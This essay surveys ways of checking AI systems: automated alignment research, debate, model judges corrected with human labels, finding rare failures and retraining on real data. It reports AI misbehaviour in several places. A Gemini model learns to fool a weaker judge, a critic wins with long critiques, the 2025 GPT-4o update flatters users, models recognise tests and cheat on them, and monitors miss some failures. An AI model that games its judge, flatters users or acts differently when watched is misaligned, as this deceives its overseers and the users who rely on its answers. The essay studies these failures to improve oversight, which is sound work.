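Some researchers want AI systems to take over much of the work of aligning AI. In 2023 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, was trying to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it.

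Leike, now at Anthropic, develops the case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people may be unable to check a system far more intelligent than themselves, but they only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could understand its work because it would be in their own field, and the model could then work out how to align stronger systems.

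Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this plan. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten common failures out of small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on each. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

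The agents had benchmarks because people had already defined each failure and built tests for it. Leike admits that Anthropic's team made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for a good answer. One such task is deciding whether a model's honesty on a test shows that a much stronger successor will be honest in use.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail on these tasks even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Models that share parameters and training data are also likely to misjudge the same things. In one example, an AI system produces ten papers that each suggest its successor is safe, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave.

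More papers can then raise confidence only up to a limit, as with judges who share a bias. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an unsafe model would in that case pass as often as a safe one, a developer who started out 50% sure that the model is safe could never become more than about 91% sure.

In most fields, later research or practical failures would expose a faulty theory. In alignment, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error. Leike suggests compensating for models' weak judgment, for example by having them replicate the most interesting results many times. That would catch flukes, but not a false assumption that every replication shares. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety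 research independently.

### Debate

A judge who cannot assess an answer may still be able to assess an objection to it. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each side has a reason to point out what the other leaves out.

To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. In several early experiments, the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate helped judges in this setup more than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence.

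In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. The questions were coding and logic problems with checkable answers, and a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A critic that was no better than the judge helped little.

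Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. For a given gap in skill, debate succeeded most often, but all four games succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

Debate can also supply the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker, frozen judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. When the same model also played the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that as training continued. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%.

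The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs, it won almost every case by writing long critiques, until the researchers limited their length. Because one model played both roles, the critic could expose flaws that the solver had an incentive to hide, but it was less likely to expose a misconception they shared.

Debate also helped human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and designed the experiment so that about half began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The gain is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude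 Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Style can sway human judges as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. That side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

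All these experiments used questions with known answers. On a question of value, a judge can still learn from a debate about consequences and objections they had not considered. If the right values are the ones people would endorse after reflection, hearing both sides is part of that reflection. But jargon can persuade people without giving them better reasons, and moral questions have no known answers that researchers could use to detect when this has happened.

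One part of the detective experiment would still work. A developer could change only the style of the arguments for and against favouring younger kidney patients. If the verdicts shifted, some judges must have been responding to something other than the reasons.

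## What an external check needs, and how much is enough

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot that tells patients how many tablets they can take, and a pharmacist reviews some of its answers. The review can fail in five ways, and each shows something an external check needs.

- **Independent errors.** If the pharmacist and the chatbot both rely on a leaflet with a misprinted dose, the pharmacist will approve the wrong answer.
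- **Readings the system cannot shape.** If the chatbot writes the summaries that the pharmacist reads, it can leave out its worst answers.
- **Coverage.** If the pharmacist sees only conversations with adults, nobody will notice wrong doses for children.
- **Detail.** Two tablets may be safe for someone who weighs 70 kg and dangerous for a child of 20 kg. If the record leaves out the patient's weight, the safe and dangerous answers look identical, and by the partition argument no amount of care will separate them.
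- **Power.** If the pharmacist reports a wrong dose and nobody changes the chatbot, patients will keep getting it.

Correcting an error requires all five, but detecting one requires all except power, since the pharmacist can know that the chatbot is wrong without being able to fix it.

A powerful judge can do harm when it lacks relevant details. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what judge models could see. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources did not say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a price per square foot. On a benchmark of similar claims, where chance is 0.5, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most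 expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it.

Kumar and colleagues then had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge could not see the instructions the answers had to follow, the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when the model revised without feedback, and to 90% when it was given a correct list of its failures. The researchers work for the AI company Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set in advance. But the harm from uninformed feedback also appeared with a second family of judges.

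### Five common checks compared

| Check | Independent errors? | Beyond the system's influence? | Coverage | Detail | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Yes | Yes, if the system cannot edit it | Every program it receives | Whether the code is valid, not whether it does the right thing | If a failure blocks the code |
| Proof checker | Yes, for gaps in a proof | Yes, but the system may write the statement to prove | Every step of the proof | Whether the proof is valid, not whether the statement fits the problem | If a failure blocks the result |
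| Experiment | Yes, if the instruments are sound | Yes, unless the system picks which results to report | The conditions tried | Whatever the instruments measure | If someone acts on the result |
| Users | Partly, since they may share its misconceptions | No, since its answers can persuade them | Common cases, few rare ones | Often only a rating | Through complaints, or if ratings become a reward |
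| Auditor | Often | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Depends on access | Depends on access | If a regulator or the company acts |

Compilers and proof checkers are the most independent checks, but they provide the least detail. People can often supply the missing detail with little effort. A mathematician who reads a formal statement can see that it misrepresents the problem, which takes far less work than checking a long proof. Running a program on test inputs shows whether it does the right thing, though only on those inputs. The Gujarat reforms show how much auditors' terms of employment matter.

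### Correcting a judge with a few labels

Having pharmacists review every answer would be too expensive, so the pharmacy might have a model judge most of them. It can then use *anchor labels*, a small set of judgments from an external check, to measure the model's errors and correct for them. The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced.

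Suppose the judge passes 95% of 10,000 answers. Pharmacists label a random sample of 200 that the judge has also assessed. The judge passes 18 answers that the pharmacists fail and fails 2 that they pass. On this sample, the judge's pass rate is too high by (18 − 2)/200, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 95% gives a corrected pass rate of 87%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.0475/10,000 + 0.0936/200) = 0.043,

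or about 4 points. Here 0.0475 is the variance of the judge's verdicts, and 0.0936 is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the pharmacists' label. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so even ten million verdicts from the judge would leave the margin at 4.2 points.

The method needs no assumptions about how the judge errs, so it works even if the judge makes a consistent error. But the labelled answers must be a random sample, and the labels must be right. About 900 of the 9,500 answers that the judge passed are probably wrong, and the corrected rate doesn't show the pharmacy which ones.

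The judge adds little precision. If it passed 190 of the 200 labelled answers, the pharmacists passed 174, which is also 87%. Their labels alone would give a margin of 4.7 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts help only about as much as 40 extra labels would. A judge that decided by flipping a coin would make the estimate worse, widening the margin to 8.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the labels.

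### How much a weak judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no better method would change this much. They consider unbiased estimates of one model's score that use a random sample of labels and any number of verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, the judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most

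1/(1 − ρ²).

They also prove that ρ² is at most a half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. In that case, 200 labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most 400 labels alone. The judge errs at least as often as the model fails, so its mistakes obscure the failures it is supposed to count.

In practice the savings were usually smaller. On two benchmarks, using a judge less than doubled the value of the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of the labels by up to four. Such a judge is most likely for tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

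An accurate judge can still rank models in the wrong order when they are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 10 more. The judge marks these extra correct answers as wrong, and it marks the models' remaining mistakes as right because it makes the same ones. It therefore gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 90, although B is more accurate.

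Developers can reduce the number of human labels they need even further by making assumptions. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, assume that a few underlying skills explain how models perform and how judges score them. They learn these skills from automated scores, then use human labels to find out which skills people value. With about 10% of the human labels, they could recover the models' rankings in each category of prompts. This doesn't contradict the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because the method combines information from many models. But the method could miss a new kind of failure that none of the automated judges detects.

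Sometimes a developer only needs to decide whether to correct a judge at all, for example one that prefers long answers. Those answers might be better or might only look better, and the developer cannot tell which from the judge's choices alone. If every long answer is assumed to be one point better and the judge's bias towards length one point smaller, the predicted choices are exactly the same. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgments, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the bias. Developers who correct for length anyway assume that long answers are no better on average, and if that is false, the correction can make the ranking worse.

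About ten anchor labels were enough to test whether the correction helped. In 6,000 trial decisions with at least ten labels, no harmful correction passed the test, although the data only rule out an error rate above 6%. Another remedy is to show the judge the same content at two lengths, so that quality stays the same while length changes.

### Finding rare failures

An average of 87% says little about rare disasters. If a share q of answers recommends a fatal dose, the chance that n random answers include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must fall to 5%, which gives

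n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

If one answer in 10,000 recommends a fatal dose, the pharmacists must read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If they find none in the 200 answers they have labelled, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 failures, or a million answers. These figures assume that the pharmacists recognise every fatal dose they read. If they recognise only half, they must read twice as many answers, and the 1.5% limit rises to 3%.

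A judge can make the search much easier, but only for failures it can detect. Suppose it flags 1% of all answers, and these include half of the fatal doses. One in 200 flagged answers then contains a fatal dose, so reading 600 of them gives a 95% chance of finding one. The other half are errors that the judge shares with the chatbot, so a developer who reviews only flagged answers will never find them. For the same chance of finding one of these, the pharmacists would have to read about 60,000 of the answers that the judge accepted.

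### Buying labels for doubtful cases

Labels can also go directly into training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on maths problems using the majority vote, but obtained the correct answers to 20% of the problems. They compared several ways of choosing which problems to label. The table shows the average scores of three Qwen3 models on six maths benchmarks.

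| Correct answers bought | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, where the votes were most divided | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by the new method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Getting outside answers to the questions where the votes were most divided hardly helped, and training still collapsed. One likely reason is that a mistake the model makes every time doesn't divide the votes.

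The new method uses two small classifiers trained on the correct answers already obtained. One predicts whether the majority is right. Where it probably isn't, the other predicts how much the correct answer would change the training update. The method requests the most useful answers, trains on votes it classifies as reliable, and drops the remaining problems. Dropping them probably accounts for part of the gain, because other selection methods also did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the correct answers they had obtained. The researchers also aimed for the best checkpoint of each run, which can't be identified without correct answers.

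### How much real data keeps retraining stable

For a model that retrains on its own output, fresh real data serve as the external check. Two theoretical results show how the benefit depends on r, the share of new data that is real. *From Collapse to Improvement* covers a simple language model that discards its old data each round and always trains on the same number of examples. If R₀ is the squared error of a model trained on one round of real data, and each round is large, the error settles at about

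R₀ / (1 − (1 − r)²).

Turgeman and Tirer study a bell-curve model that keeps its old data. The estimated average keeps getting more accurate, but when the fraction r of new data that is real is below one half, the squared error falls only in proportion to N^(−2r), where N is the total number of examples.

| Real share of new data | Long-run error if old data are discarded | Data needed to halve the error if old data are kept |
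|---|---|---|
| 100% | R₀ | 2 times as much |
| 50% | 1.3 R₀ | A little over 2 times |
| 25% | 2.3 R₀ | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 R₀ | 32 times |
| 1% | 50 R₀ | About 10¹⁵ times |

The finding that any constant share of real data is enough in the long run is little help to a developer whose data is only 1% real. Identifying the real examples would help a lot. In a simulation by Turgeman and Tirer with a million examples, of which 90% to 95% were generated, keeping only the real ones would have cut the squared error about a thousandfold.

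These figures come from simple models and do not set a safe share for language models. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator, which improved on its first version whenever some of the new images were real. But when the real share was small, the improvement eventually stopped, which their theory does not predict. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that without certain technical assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly even if the original data stay in the training set. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping human data in every round and notes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task.

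### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, feedback from real users misled OpenAI. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials also rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, so this one was a poor test of a model trained to earn them. Although the users were outside the system, the model could influence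 their ratings by pleasing them.

The checks also lacked coverage and detail. None of OpenAI's release tests tracked flattery, and the user trial did not measure it in enough detail. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had no power to stop the release, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good. Wider use exposed the problem within days, but only after the update had reached the public.

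Recent models also often recognise tests, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour in use.

A check that works at first can also lose coverage because developers trust it. Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases a change if it does well in automated tests, drops it if it does badly, and tries it on users only if the result is unclear. The company then stops learning how users respond to the changes it was surest about. If the tests stop predicting what users want, the remaining user trials may look the same as before. Schultzberg proposes also trying a random share of the seemingly safe changes on users. In 183 past experiments from the news site Upworthy, automated scores predicted users' responses so weakly that his rule would have sent every change to a user trial.

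### Who checks the checker

The pharmacists can be wrong too. If they wrongly approve 3% of all answers and make no other mistakes, the chatbot's true success rate is 84%, not 87%. More labels from the same pharmacists will only make the 87% estimate more precise. Someone has to check the pharmacists, and someone has to check that person, which seems to start an endless series.

In practice, each new level can be much smaller than the one below it. By the 3/q rule, a specialist who re-examines 100 random labels has a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the pharmacists' mistakes. The specialist can make mistakes, but not the same ones as the pharmacists.

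AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a check of this kind. AISI used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its tests, and estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because people may also overlook the subtlest cases.

A series of checks can also ultimately depend on a model's judgments without the results making this obvious. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used scores for 54 cases as the correct answers. Human experts scored 15 of the cases, and a model calibrated on those experts scored the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, agreement with these answers is mostly agreement with another model.

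For some questions, the series of checks can end with a measurement. A blood test can show that a patient took too much of a drug, whatever the chatbot, the pharmacist and the specialist believed. The test can also be wrong, but probably not for the same reason as a check that relied on a misprinted leaflet. No measurement can settle questions of value, such as who should get a kidney first, so checks on those questions have to end with people's judgments.
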